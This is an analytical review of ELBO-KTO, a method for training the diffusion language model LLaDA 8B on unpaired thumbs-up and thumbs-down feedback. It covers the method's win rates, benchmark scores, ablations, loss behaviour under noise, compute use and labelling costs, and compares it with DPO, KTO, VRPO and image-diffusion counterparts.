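The experiments start from LLaDA 8B Instruct and use two public datasets. The main settings were:

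| | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback-Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 13,500 labelled responses | 61,100 pairs, split into single responses |
| Draws per ELBO | 8 | 4 |
| β | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |

Both label weights were 1, and each run went through the data once. On eight H100 GPUs, scoring the smaller dataset with the reference model took 37 minutes, and training on it took 172 minutes.

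The trained model and the original answered the same test prompts, and GPT-4o mini picked the better answer. It judged each pair in both orders, and a model won only if its answer was picked both times. Any other outcome was a tie. The adjusted win rate counts each tie as half a win, so a model as good as the original should score 50%. The table gives 90% intervals where the team reports them.

| Answers compared with the original model's | kto-mix-14k, % | UltraFeedback-Binary, % |
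|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO, judged by GPT-4o mini | 65.9 (63.7–68.0) | 62.3 (60.9–63.7) |
| ELBO-KTO, judged by GPT-4.1 mini | 63.8 (61.7–66.1) | 62.2 (60.7–63.7) |
| ELBO-KTO, win only if both judges agree | 63.1 (61.2–64.9) | 61.4 (60.1–62.7) |
| Dataset's desirable answers, judged by GPT-4o mini | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| Dataset's undesirable answers, judged by GPT-4o mini | 47.3 | 40.0 |

Every interval for ELBO-KTO is well above 50%, so the improvement is not due to the choice of test prompts. The intervals come from resampling those prompts and do not include variation between training runs.

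An adjusted win rate does not show how many comparisons were ties. On UltraFeedback-Binary, the width of the interval is consistent with roughly 45% wins, 35% ties and 20% losses. Cohen's kappa between the two judges (0 is agreement no better than chance, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.56 on kto-mix-14k and 0.61 on UltraFeedback-Binary. With the split above, 0.61 would mean that the judges gave the same verdict on about three prompts in four. Both judges are small OpenAI models released about a year apart, so they may share preferences that human readers would not.

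The scores of the datasets' own answers help explain the trained model's results. On UltraFeedback-Binary, the model scored 62.3% and the desirable answers scored 61.6%, a difference well within the interval. On kto-mix-14k, the desirable answers scored 70.1%, and the model closed about three-quarters of the gap between 50% and that score. The undesirable answers in that dataset scored 47.3%, so the judge rated them almost as good as LLaDA's answers before training. The "undesirable" label there mostly means "worse than the other answer", and training lowered the likelihood of many responses that were probably acceptable.

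Some of the gain may come from imitating other models' answers. UltraFeedback contains answers by models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and ELBO-KTO raises the likelihood of the desirable ones. The team does not report a run of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the desirable answers alone, which would show how much the model learned from the undesirable answers and the KTO loss.

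Answer length is another possible explanation. Automatic judges tend to prefer long answers, but Jindal and colleagues don't report answer lengths or a length-corrected win rate. They capped both models' answers at 512 tokens, which limits the difference in length but doesn't eliminate it. The training loss doesn't adjust for length either. The ELBO is a sum over tokens, so longer responses tend to have margins further from zero. If desirable answers in the data were usually longer, the model could have learned to write more.

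The team also tested the UltraFeedback-Binary model on five standard benchmarks, using the same decoding settings for both models on each.

| Test | Original model, % | ELBO-KTO, % |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.5 | 82.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.9 | 64.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.0 | 77.3 |

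Only the GSM8K score changed substantially, with 43 more correct answers out of 1,319. The tests have fixed answers, so a judge's bias toward longer text cannot explain this gain. GPQA rose by three correct answers out of 448. The results on the four tests other than GSM8K mainly show that preference training did little damage. HumanEval is weak evidence even of that, because both models generated 16 tokens at a time (512 tokens in 32 steps) and scored well below the 49.4% that Zhu and colleagues measured for the original model.

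### When one label is scarce

Jindal and colleagues imitated feedback in which one label is rare by removing some of the desirable or undesirable responses from kto-mix-14k. They then raised the weight of the rarer label until both labels had the same total weight. Removing either kind of response lowered the win rate, but removing desirable responses lowered it far more. They link this to desirable examples contributing more to training, a pattern Ethayarajh and colleagues also found.

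The batch mean cannot be the cause of this asymmetry, because it has the same effect whether desirable or undesirable responses are rare. At a ratio of ten to one, nearly half of all batches of eight would contain only the more common kind, and the loss would compare those responses only with each other.

A simpler explanation is the quality of the data. The desirable answers in kto-mix-14k are clearly better than the original model's, while the undesirable ones are about as good as the model's, so the model can learn more from the desirable half. The undesirable half might matter more in a dataset whose undesirable answers contained serious errors. If the result does carry over to real products, an application whose users mostly click thumbs-down would collect the less useful kind of feedback.

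### Which parts of the method matter

The team trained models on kto-mix-14k with and without the batch mean, using three combinations of β and learning rate.

| β | Learning rate | No reference point, % | Batch mean, % | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 60.6 | 65.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.000001 | 57.4 | 64.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.000005 | 55.5 | 64.8 | 9.3 |

The gain is too large to come from lower noise. The batch mean cuts the variance of the centred margins by only an eighth, whereas halving the number of draws from eight to four, which should roughly double the variance, led to a drop of 3.4 points. More likely, subtracting the mean helps by keeping responses on the steep part of the curve. The table supports this explanation, because the batch mean helped more with a higher β, which makes the curve flatten sooner, and with a higher learning rate, which moves the margins further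 from their starting point.

The batch of four in the first example also indicates how far the margins must have moved. Without the batch mean, its loss would still have been 0.451 to three decimal places, and the factors would have been almost the same. When β is 0.1, a response's margin has to be about 18 away from the reference point before its factor falls by half. The batch mean can make a large difference only if many margins reach that size, which they easily can for responses of several hundred tokens.

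"No reference point" here means a reference point of zero. The results show that the batch mean works better than zero, but the team did not test KTO's mismatched pairs or the halfway point of Jung and colleagues.

In slides for an ICLR 2026 workshop, Jindal and colleagues added three comparisons of ways to estimate the ELBO, also on kto-mix-14k.

| Masking levels × maskings at each | Shared draws | Adjusted win rate, % |
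|---|---|---|
| 2 × 1 | Yes | 57.0 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 62.5 |
| 8 × 1 | Yes | 65.9 |
| 4 × 2 | Yes | 64.6 |
| 1 × 8 | Yes | 66.0 |
| 8 × 1 | No | 61.1 |

More draws help, and the improvement from four to eight is larger than any Zhu and colleagues saw for the same step. The UltraFeedback-Binary model used only four draws, so it might have done better with eight. Sharing draws between the policy and the reference model adds 4.8 points without extra computation. This fits the calculation that separate draws leave most responses with very little weight. Even without sharing, the model scored 11 points above an even result, because the direction of each update depends on the label, not on the noisy margin.

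Spreading the draws over many masking levels made no difference. Eight maskings at a single level scored 66.0% and one masking at each of eight levels scored 65.9%, a gap well within the interval of about two points on either side. The paper cites the first and third comparisons as confirmation of its theory. But the theory also predicts that spreading the draws lowers noise, and spreading them did not produce a better model.

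The fit to LLaDA 8B's score variances suggests that eight maskings at one level produce a noisier margin than two draws at different levels, with a variance of about 7.1 against 4.4. Yet the noisier setting had a win rate 9 points higher, so the variance of the margin cannot be the main reason why more draws help. With eight draws, each response also contributes gradients from eight partly masked texts to a training step instead of two, which gives the network more to learn from even when all eight have the same masking level. Each setting seems to reflect one training run, so repeated runs would be needed to confirm this.

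### Pairs split into single responses

Both datasets come from paired data rather than from ratings that users gave to single answers. UltraFeedback-Binary consists of pairs, which Jindal and colleagues split. The smaller dataset, kto-mix-14k, is the single-response version of a paired dataset called dpo-mix-7k.

Splitting pairs produces unusually convenient data because the two labels are equally common and every prompt appears once with each, so the desirable and undesirable responses cover the same subjects. KTO should work best under these conditions. They matter even more for ELBO-KTO, whose loss depends mainly on the difference between the average margins of the two groups. If the good ratings were mostly for writing and the bad ones mostly for code, the model could reduce the loss just by favouring writing over code.

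Jung and colleagues built a test for this problem with autoregressive models. They took desirable responses from one set of prompts and undesirable responses from another, then varied the share of prompts that appeared with both labels. They also derived more realistic labels from UltraFeedback's helpfulness scores. Taking one model's answers at a time, they counted the top score of 5 as a thumbs-up and any lower score as a thumbs-down, so a good answer keeps its thumbs-up even if another model wrote a better one. Both procedures would work for ELBO-KTO and would come much closer to the feedback it is meant to use.

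All the experiments also use one base model, LLaDA 8B. ELBO estimates for newer models that generate text in blocks may be more or less noisy, so the best number of draws and the benefit of sharing them could differ. The team lists human evaluation and a principled way of choosing the label weights among the next steps.

### Other methods for unpaired feedback

ELBO-KTO still seems to be the only published method that trains a diffusion language model directly on stored good-or-bad labels. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 methods for training these models after pretraining, as of August 2026. It places only LLaDA 1.5's VRPO and ELBO-KTO under human preference alignment. The list omits D2-DPO, stepwise decomposition and AR-MAP, but all three learn from several responses to the same prompt. For images, Diffusion-KTO had already applied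 KTO's approach to diffusion models in 2024.

Most of the methods that Ma and colleagues list use reinforcement learning, which also gives each response its own score. In most of them, however, the policy generates new responses during training, and each needs a score immediately. For open-ended writing, a developer would first have to train a reward model on the stored thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ELBO-KTO doesn't need a reward model, but it can learn only from responses that already have a label.

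Methods that learn from responses the current policy did not generate are closer to ELBO-KTO in this respect. In *Energy Matching based Preference Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, Shankar (2026) observes that existing policy-gradient methods do not suit these models and proposes one such method based on energy matching. It came from work on improving reasoning rather than on using ratings from a product.

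ELBO-KTO may lack successors partly because researchers can now produce pairs easily. For the audio model DIFFA-2, which came out three months after ELBO-KTO, Zhou and colleagues had a language model write a flawed alternative to each good answer. This works when developers already have good answers and know what kind of error to add. A company with millions of ratings on single answers has neither, and it would have to generate and judge a second answer to every prompt before it could use a paired method.

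## Paired and unpaired training compared

ELBO-KTO has higher win rates than LLaDA 1.5, which was trained on pairs with VRPO. The two models also differ in many other ways, so these win rates don't show whether unpaired training is better. In several of the more controlled comparisons on autoregressive models, KTO matches or beats DPO on the same data. One experiment suggests that the shape of KTO's loss matters more than the absence of pairs. Both approaches need about the same compute per response, so any large saving from unpaired training must come from cheaper labels.

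### ELBO-KTO against LLaDA 1.5

Both models started as LLaDA 8B Instruct, so *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* compares each with that original model. GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

| Model | Training data | kto-mix-14k, adjusted win rate, % | UltraFeedback-Binary, adjusted win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | The training part of each test's own dataset | 65.9 | 62.3 |
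| LLaDA 1.5 | 350,000 pairs from a separate, internal collection | 57.2 | 60.3 |

Jindal and colleagues say that comparing ELBO-KTO with LLaDA 1.5 is "not an apples-to-apples comparison". They still conclude that targeted data and unpaired training can be more sample-efficient than a larger and broader set of pairs. The results don't separate the effect of targeted data from that of unpaired training. ELBO-KTO was trained separately on each dataset and tested on new prompts from the same dataset, so its training data included similar questions and labels. A single LLaDA 1.5 model was tested on both datasets, and about a third of its training pairs were creative writing. A paired method trained on the same two datasets might have improved just as much as ELBO-KTO.

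The lead on UltraFeedback-Binary is also small, at 2.0 points. ELBO-KTO's 90% interval runs from 60.9% to 63.7%, and LLaDA 1.5's 60.3%, which has no interval, lies just below it. If LLaDA 1.5 had an equally wide interval and the errors were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.0 points. Using the same prompts for both models probably reduces that margin, but variation between training runs, which the intervals leave out, would increase it. The 8.7-point lead on kto-mix-14k is too large to come from the choice of test prompts.

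On tests with fixed answers, LLaDA 1.5 improved more over the original model than ELBO-KTO did. It gained 4.7 points on GSM8K, 3.6 on GPQA and 3.0 on HumanEval, while ELBO-KTO trained on UltraFeedback-Binary gained 3.3, 0.7 and 0. These figures don't isolate the effect of pairing either, because LLaDA 1.5's training data included mathematics and code, and its developers reported the best of several decoding settings for each test.

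Jindal and colleagues left LLaDA 1.5 out of the main results table in their April 2026 workshop slides. The table compares ELBO-KTO only with the original model and the datasets' own answers.

A fair test would train LLaDA 8B twice on UltraFeedback-Binary, once with VRPO on the pairs and once with ELBO-KTO on the same responses, unpaired. Both runs would need the same number of draws, and each would need its own learning-rate search. The test prompts should come from a different dataset.

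### KTO and DPO on the same text data

Ethayarajh and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on autoregressive models in 2024. Starting from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, they trained one version with DPO on UltraFeedback's preference pairs and another with KTO on the same pairs split into separate examples.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | AlpacaEval 2, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
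| Fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
| KTO, both responses to each prompt | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response to each prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 |
| KTO with a logarithmic curve | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |

With one response per prompt, KTO had half the data and none of the original pairs, yet it beat DPO by 10 points on GSM8K. The model in the last row also learned from single responses, but its loss had the logarithmic shape of DPO's, and its scores were close to DPO's. Most of KTO's advantage in this experiment therefore came from the shape of its loss. KTO did worse than DPO on TydiQA, a question-answering test in several languages, where it scored 31.2 against DPO's 36.5.

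The team also trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on a mixture of three feedback datasets. GPT-4 compared their answers with reference answers from the data. When supervised fine-tuning came first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without it, KTO was significantly better on the Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, and the two methods did not differ significantly on the four Pythia models. Without fine-tuning first, DPO also made responses much longer, and some models invented further exchanges with the user.

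Human annotators favoured KTO more strongly than GPT-4 did. For Mistral 7B models trained on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations, annotators preferred KTO's answer to the reference in 72.9% of 214 comparisons and DPO's in 62.1% of another 214, a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 preferred KTO's answer in 65.2% of comparisons and DPO's in 60.0%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on only about two-thirds of individual comparisons. The comparison of ELBO-KTO with LLaDA 1.5 relies on an automatic judge, so human readers could see a larger or smaller gap, or none.

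Badrinath and colleagues found a different pattern with the same mixture of datasets. They trained five Pythia and Llama models with settings as similar as possible across methods. On average, GPT-4 Turbo preferred DPO's answers to the reference answers in 22.4% of cases and KTO's in 20.2% (each ±1.6 points). DPO was ahead on all three Pythia models, by 18.6% to 11.7% on the largest, while KTO was ahead on Llama 13B, by 41.8% to 36.1%. Fine-tuning alone averaged 29.4%, so both methods made the models worse on average.

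The team attributes the poor results on Pythia to rambling responses, which were often 5 to 10 times as long as the fine-tuned model's. The judge was asked to consider conciseness, so such responses would score badly. KTO did slightly better than DPO on safety. On the most unsafe tenth of the prompts, a classifier rated KTO's responses less safe than the reference in 45.7% of checks, and DPO's in 50.2%.

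The two studies also tested an offline version of PPO that rewards desirable responses and penalises undesirable ones, so it needs no pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it matched DPO on every model except the largest. In Badrinath and colleagues' experiments it scored 31.7%, well above DPO and KTO. Training without pairs can therefore work well, but whether it does depends on the loss, the base model and the training settings.

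### Diffusion-KTO and Diffusion-DPO on images

Image diffusion models also lack a likelihood that is easy to compute, because many sequences of denoising steps can lead to the same image. Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO both avoid this problem by comparing the policy with the reference model one denoising step at a time. In this respect, diffusion language models are more like image diffusion models than autoregressive language models.

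In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) introduced Diffusion-KTO and used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of paired image preferences. They labelled an image desirable if it had won at least one comparison and undesirable otherwise, which gave 237,530 desirable and 690,538 undesirable images. They drew 80% of the training samples from the desirable set, so each desirable image appeared about 12 times as often as each undesirable one.

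Human judges preferred Diffusion-KTO's image to Diffusion-DPO's in 69% of comparisons. The study collected 300 judgements on 100 prompts. If a third of those judgements compared these two methods, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 78%, which shows a clear lead for Diffusion-KTO but leaves its size uncertain.

Automatic measures also favoured Diffusion-KTO, but by varying margins. It won 78.4% of comparisons on ImageReward and 61.8% on PickScore, two models that predict human preferences, but only 53.2% on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Li and colleagues used the released Diffusion-DPO model instead of training their own, so differences in training settings and in how often each image appeared may explain part of the lead.

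In *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored both methods on three sets of prompts using four automatic measures. Diffusion-KTO had the higher average in 10 of the 12 cases. One exception was PickScore on Pick-a-Pic prompts, where Li and colleagues had found Diffusion-KTO ahead. This comparison also used the released Diffusion-KTO weights, so it retests the same trained model and cannot show whether a new training run would do as well.

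The study's own method, APO, learns from pairs. It changes Diffusion-DPO's loss to penalise errors more heavily in directions where the reference model's predictions are most sensitive. Its average win rate was 61% to 64% against Diffusion-KTO, depending on the prompts, and 63% to 64% against Diffusion-DPO. For image models, too, a better loss can matter more than whether the data are paired.

### When desirable examples are scarce

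Ethayarajh and colleagues removed up to 90% of the desirable responses before training Llama 7B with KTO, and raised the weight of those that remained. The model still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full data. But ELBO-KTO's win rate fell much further when Jindal and colleagues removed desirable responses than when they removed undesirable ones.

These findings are compatible. The first compares KTO with DPO, so KTO could have lost considerable performance and still outperformed DPO. The second compares ELBO-KTO with the same method trained on more data. Jindal and colleagues did not train a paired model, so their result does not show whether ELBO-KTO would still outperform VRPO when desirable responses are scarce.

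ELBO-KTO may still be less robust than KTO in this situation. With ten undesirable responses for every desirable one, nearly half of ELBO-KTO's batches of eight would contain no desirable response, compared with 5% of KTO's usual batches of 32. KTO's mismatched pairs also make its reference point less dependent on having both labels in the batch. Larger batches, or batches with a fixed share of each label, would be a simple remedy to test.

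### How each loss responds to noise

The table shows each loss and how strongly training acts on the example. In it, z is the preference score for DPO and β times the centred margin for ELBO-KTO, whose label weight is set to 1. A negative z means that the policy appears to have learned the wrong thing.

| z | DPO loss | DPO weight | KTO loss | KTO factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.00005 |
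| −4 | 4.018 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

KTO's loss and DPO's weight are both σ(−z). When z is well above zero, the two methods behave almost identically. They differ when z is far below zero, where DPO trains at nearly full strength and KTO hardly trains at all.

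Noise always raises DPO's average loss because the loss is convex. KTO's loss curve is symmetric about its centre, so noise can raise or lower its average loss, pulling it towards 0.5. For example, if noise moves z up or down by 2 with equal probability, KTO's average loss stays at 0.5 when the true value of z is 0, rises from 0.119 to 0.259 when it is 2, and falls from 0.881 to 0.741 when it is −2.

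An unlucky draw can give a well-learned pair a score of −10. DPO then trains on the pair at almost full weight, which may move the policy further from the reference model than intended. KTO would skip a response with the same error.

KTO's protection slows training when noise affects most of the data. For an example with a true z of 0, symmetric noise of any size leaves DPO's average weight at 0.5, while KTO's average factor shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the noise. Very noisy estimates, such as those from separate draws, therefore slow ELBO-KTO's training in a way that they do not slow DPO's.

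To illustrate the effect of the curve, Li and colleagues trained tiny diffusion models on one cluster of points in a plane, then fine-tuned them with a desirable cluster and an undesirable one. With a logarithmic curve like DPO's, the model moved so far from the undesirable points that it also missed the desirable ones. With a curve that bends the opposite way, the model stayed close to the desirable points but still produced some undesirable ones. KTO's S-shaped curve gave the best balance. All three models learned from single examples, so pairing could not have caused the differences.

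Training with a bounded loss can still be unstable in some ways. Wang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model to generate points on a circle in a 32-dimensional space, then used DPO and KTO to shift the points towards one half of the circle. Both methods moved the points towards that half, but they also produced many points off the circle.

Direct evidence on the stability of diffusion language models is limited. Zhu and colleagues repeated VRPO training with three random seeds, but Jindal and colleagues report no repeated runs for ELBO-KTO. Without repeated runs of ELBO-KTO, it is unclear which method gives more consistent results, although the shape of the loss can suggest how each might fail.

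### Comparing the error bounds

Both papers bound how far estimation noise can move the loss from its value with exact ELBOs. The bounds look similar, but their variance terms are scaled differently. VRPO's V is the variance of the preference score, which includes β, while ELBO-KTO's Ψ is the variance of a centred margin before multiplication by β.

The earlier ELBO-KTO example used batches of eight, β = 0.1, label weights of 1, and independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 in each margin, which gave Ψ = 21.9. With the same errors and β, V = 0.5.

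| | VRPO | ELBO-KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the bias of the loss | √V | λ_max × (β/4) × √Ψ |
| In this example | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Limit on the variance of the loss | 4V | (λ_max × β/4)² × Ψ |
| In this example, as a standard deviation | 1.41 | 0.12 |
| Loss of an untrained policy without noise | 0.69 | 0.50 |

ELBO-KTO's limit on the bias is about six times smaller than VRPO's. A factor of 4 comes from the slope of the loss function, which is at most 1 for DPO and 1/4 for KTO. Another factor of about 1.4 arises because VRPO's score contains the noise from two responses. Subtracting the batch mean accounts for the rest. The gap between the limits on the standard deviation is twice as large, mostly because VRPO's proof has a loose factor of 4.

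Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies its error bound by the same constant, but need not change what the model learns, so ELBO-KTO's smaller bounds are not evidence that it learns better. ELBO-KTO uses AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so doubling the loss would have almost no effect on training. Doubling it would also give an untrained response the same weight as in DPO. The bound would double, and the gap in the bias bounds would shrink from sixfold to threefold. Setting both label weights to zero would make the bound zero, but the model would learn nothing.

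Where KTO's loss is almost constant, a large error in the margin has little effect on it, and so does a real improvement in the policy. The bounds on the loss therefore do not show how well the two methods learn. To compare that, researchers would have to measure the error in a noisy gradient relative to the size of the exact one.

### Hard examples and wrong labels

Because its curve is flat, KTO gives almost no weight to difficult examples as well as mislabelled ones. At z = −4, its factor is 0.018 for both kinds of example, while DPO's weight is 0.982.

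Which behaviour is better depends on what share of the labels on such examples are wrong. Suppose correct and incorrect labels push the model in opposite directions with equal force. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the net push is in the right direction and 60% as strong as it would be if every label were correct. DPO applies almost all of that push, and KTO applies about 2% of it. If 60% of the labels are wrong, the net push is in the wrong direction, and KTO avoids most of the damage.

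Ethayarajh and colleagues similarly expect DPO to work better when preferences contain little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to work better when they contain more. They also suggest that contradictory judgements in public datasets explain KTO's good results there, but their experiments do not vary the share of wrong labels to test this.

With a higher β, more examples fall in the flat tails of KTO's loss, where they have little effect on training. In the UltraFeedback experiments, KTO scored 54.0 on GSM8K with β at 0.01, 53.5 at 0.1 and 45.0 at 0.5. This is consistent with some of those examples being useful, but BBH scores did not follow the same pattern. They were 49.8, 52.6 and 51.8 at the same three settings.

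Long responses are affected most, because their margins tend to be further from zero. An average error of 0.1 per token gives a margin of −5 for a 50-token answer and −50 for a 500-token answer. If the reference point is 0 and β is 0.1, KTO's factor is 0.235 for the short answer and 0.007 for the long one. KTO would therefore give little weight to long responses that the model has learned badly. DPO would give more weight to the long response, provided its partner in the pair had a margin near zero. Dividing the margin by response length would reduce this difference but also change the objective.

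### Does unpaired training halve the compute?

Jindal and colleagues say that ELBO-KTO needs half as many passes through the network as DPO. This is true for each training example, but a DPO example contains two responses and an ELBO-KTO example only one. With eight draws per ELBO, the numbers of forward passes are:

| | VRPO | ELBO-KTO |
|---|---|---|
| One training example | 32 | 16 |
| One response | 16 | 16 |
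| 61,100 pairs, or the same responses split up | 1.96 million | 1.96 million |

Training on all the responses takes the same number of forward passes with ELBO-KTO as with DPO, and the same number of backward passes, which compute the gradients. With either method, developers can also score the responses with the reference model in advance. ELBO-KTO avoids the extra passes that KTO needs for its mismatched pairs, but this saving only brings it level with DPO.

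ELBO-KTO can use less memory than a simple implementation of DPO. DPO needs the ELBOs of both responses to compute the weight of a pair, so a simple implementation stores the intermediate results for both until it has computed the gradient. ELBO-KTO can keep one response on each GPU and exchange only the margins to compute the batch average. This roughly halves the memory for intermediate results, or allows twice as many examples in a batch. DPO could also process one response at a time, but it would need an extra forward pass to compute the weights first.

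Unpaired training would also save compute if the model could learn enough from fewer responses. KTO's results with one response per prompt suggest that autoregressive models can. On OpenAssistant, KTO trained this way used 72% less data than standard KTO and had a win rate of 63.1%, compared with 65.2% for standard KTO and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error are nearly 4 points, so these results show that KTO performs almost as well with less data, but not that it beats DPO.

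The published training runs differ in compute mainly because they used different amounts of data. ELBO-KTO trained on 13,500 responses from kto-mix-14k, which took about 28 H100 GPU-hours, including scoring with the reference model. LLaDA 1.5 trained on 700,000 responses, which took about 405.

### The price of labels

In their slides, Jindal and colleagues describe good-or-bad feedback as "far cheaper and more abundant" than pairs, but they give no prices. Their experiments saved no labelling, because both datasets began as pairs. Diffusion-KTO's training on Pick-a-Pic saved none for the same reason.

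The saving from unpaired feedback depends on who provides the labels. Ratings from users cost the developer almost nothing to collect, but the developer still has to check them for spam and for differences between the prompts that attract good and bad ratings. Paid annotators read less to rate one answer than to compare two, but a comparison labels both answers, so paid ratings are not necessarily cheaper per answer.

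Many developers now use language models as annotators. In *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) cite the cost of human annotation as one reason. An automatic judge can compare two answers for little more than the cost of processing them, so unpaired labels save much less money than they do with human annotators. The developer still needs a second answer to each prompt, but the model can generate one.

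Human labels would cost much more than training, assuming roughly $3 an hour for an H100 and 10 cents for each human judgement. Training ELBO-KTO on kto-mix-14k would cost about $84, while 13,500 human ratings would cost $1,350. For LLaDA 1.5, training would cost about $1,200 and 350,000 human comparisons $35,000. Labels would still be more expensive in both cases if GPU time cost ten times as much. Choosing ELBO-KTO would therefore save much more for a company that already has millions of user ratings, and could avoid most of the labelling cost, than for one that pays for every label.
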